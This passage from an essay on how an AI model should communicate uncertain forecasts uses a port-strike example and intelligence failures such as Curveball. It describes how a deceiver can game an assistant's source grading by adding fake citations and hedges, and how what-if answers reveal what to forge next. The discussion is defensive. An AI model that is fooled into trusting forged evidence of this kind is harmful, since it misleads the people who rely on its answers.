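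Readers may ignore whatever the answer says about sources. Before the Iraq war, the only US intelligence official who had met Curveball raised concerns about his credibility with the CIA. Marcoci and colleagues recount that a senior member of the agency's Iraq task force wrote back that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said, and that those in power "probably aren't terribly interested" in whether he knew what he was talking about. No format would have helped those readers, but for readers who care and have little time, Hughes and colleagues recommend layers, with a plain answer on top and technical detail for anyone who asks. In their exercise, officials who knew less about AI were left out of parts of the discussion, and one said they hadn't felt confident enough to decide. But a layer that readers have to open is easy to skip, as the link to the probability table was in Wintle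 and colleagues' experiment. The first few lines should therefore include anything that could reverse the decision.

Deceivers will also tailor their writing to the grading criteria. If an assistant gives better grades to pages that cite their sources, admit uncertainty and discuss alternatives, the freight speculator can easily add all three. His post might cite two unnamed dockworkers and admit that the strike is unconfirmed. It would then be better analysis by the standards of ICD 203, but just as false. Grades should rest on a long record, a verified origin and independent corroboration, which are harder to fake, though a patient deceiver can build a record too.

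The what-if answer carries an extra risk because it tells a deceiver what to forge next. The speculator can also ask the assistant about the port and learn that a strike notice from the union would cut the estimate to 22%. Leaving this out would hinder him only slightly, since he could guess it, and would deprive the haulier of the most useful line in the answer. The assistant would do better to accept a strike notice only from a channel it already knows is the union's, and to tell the haulier to check any notice the same way.

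### The finished port answer

With these changes, the assistant might write:

> The port will probably open on Friday. I put the chance at about 85%, with a reasonable range of 75% to 95%. The only evidence of a closure is one anonymous post, which three news sites copied. The port authority denies it, but last year it denied a closure and shut the gates the next morning. The port is almost certain to open if the post is a hoax, but it will probably close if the tug crews are going on strike. Before you send the truck, you could ring the crews' union on a number you already have.

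This version gives only one central figure, and its what-if lines use words instead of percentages, because exact percentages would suggest that the assistant knows more than it does. It also leaves out the grades B2 and F4. The assistant can keep those in its records, with a copy of each page and the date it read the page, and show them to a haulier who asks.
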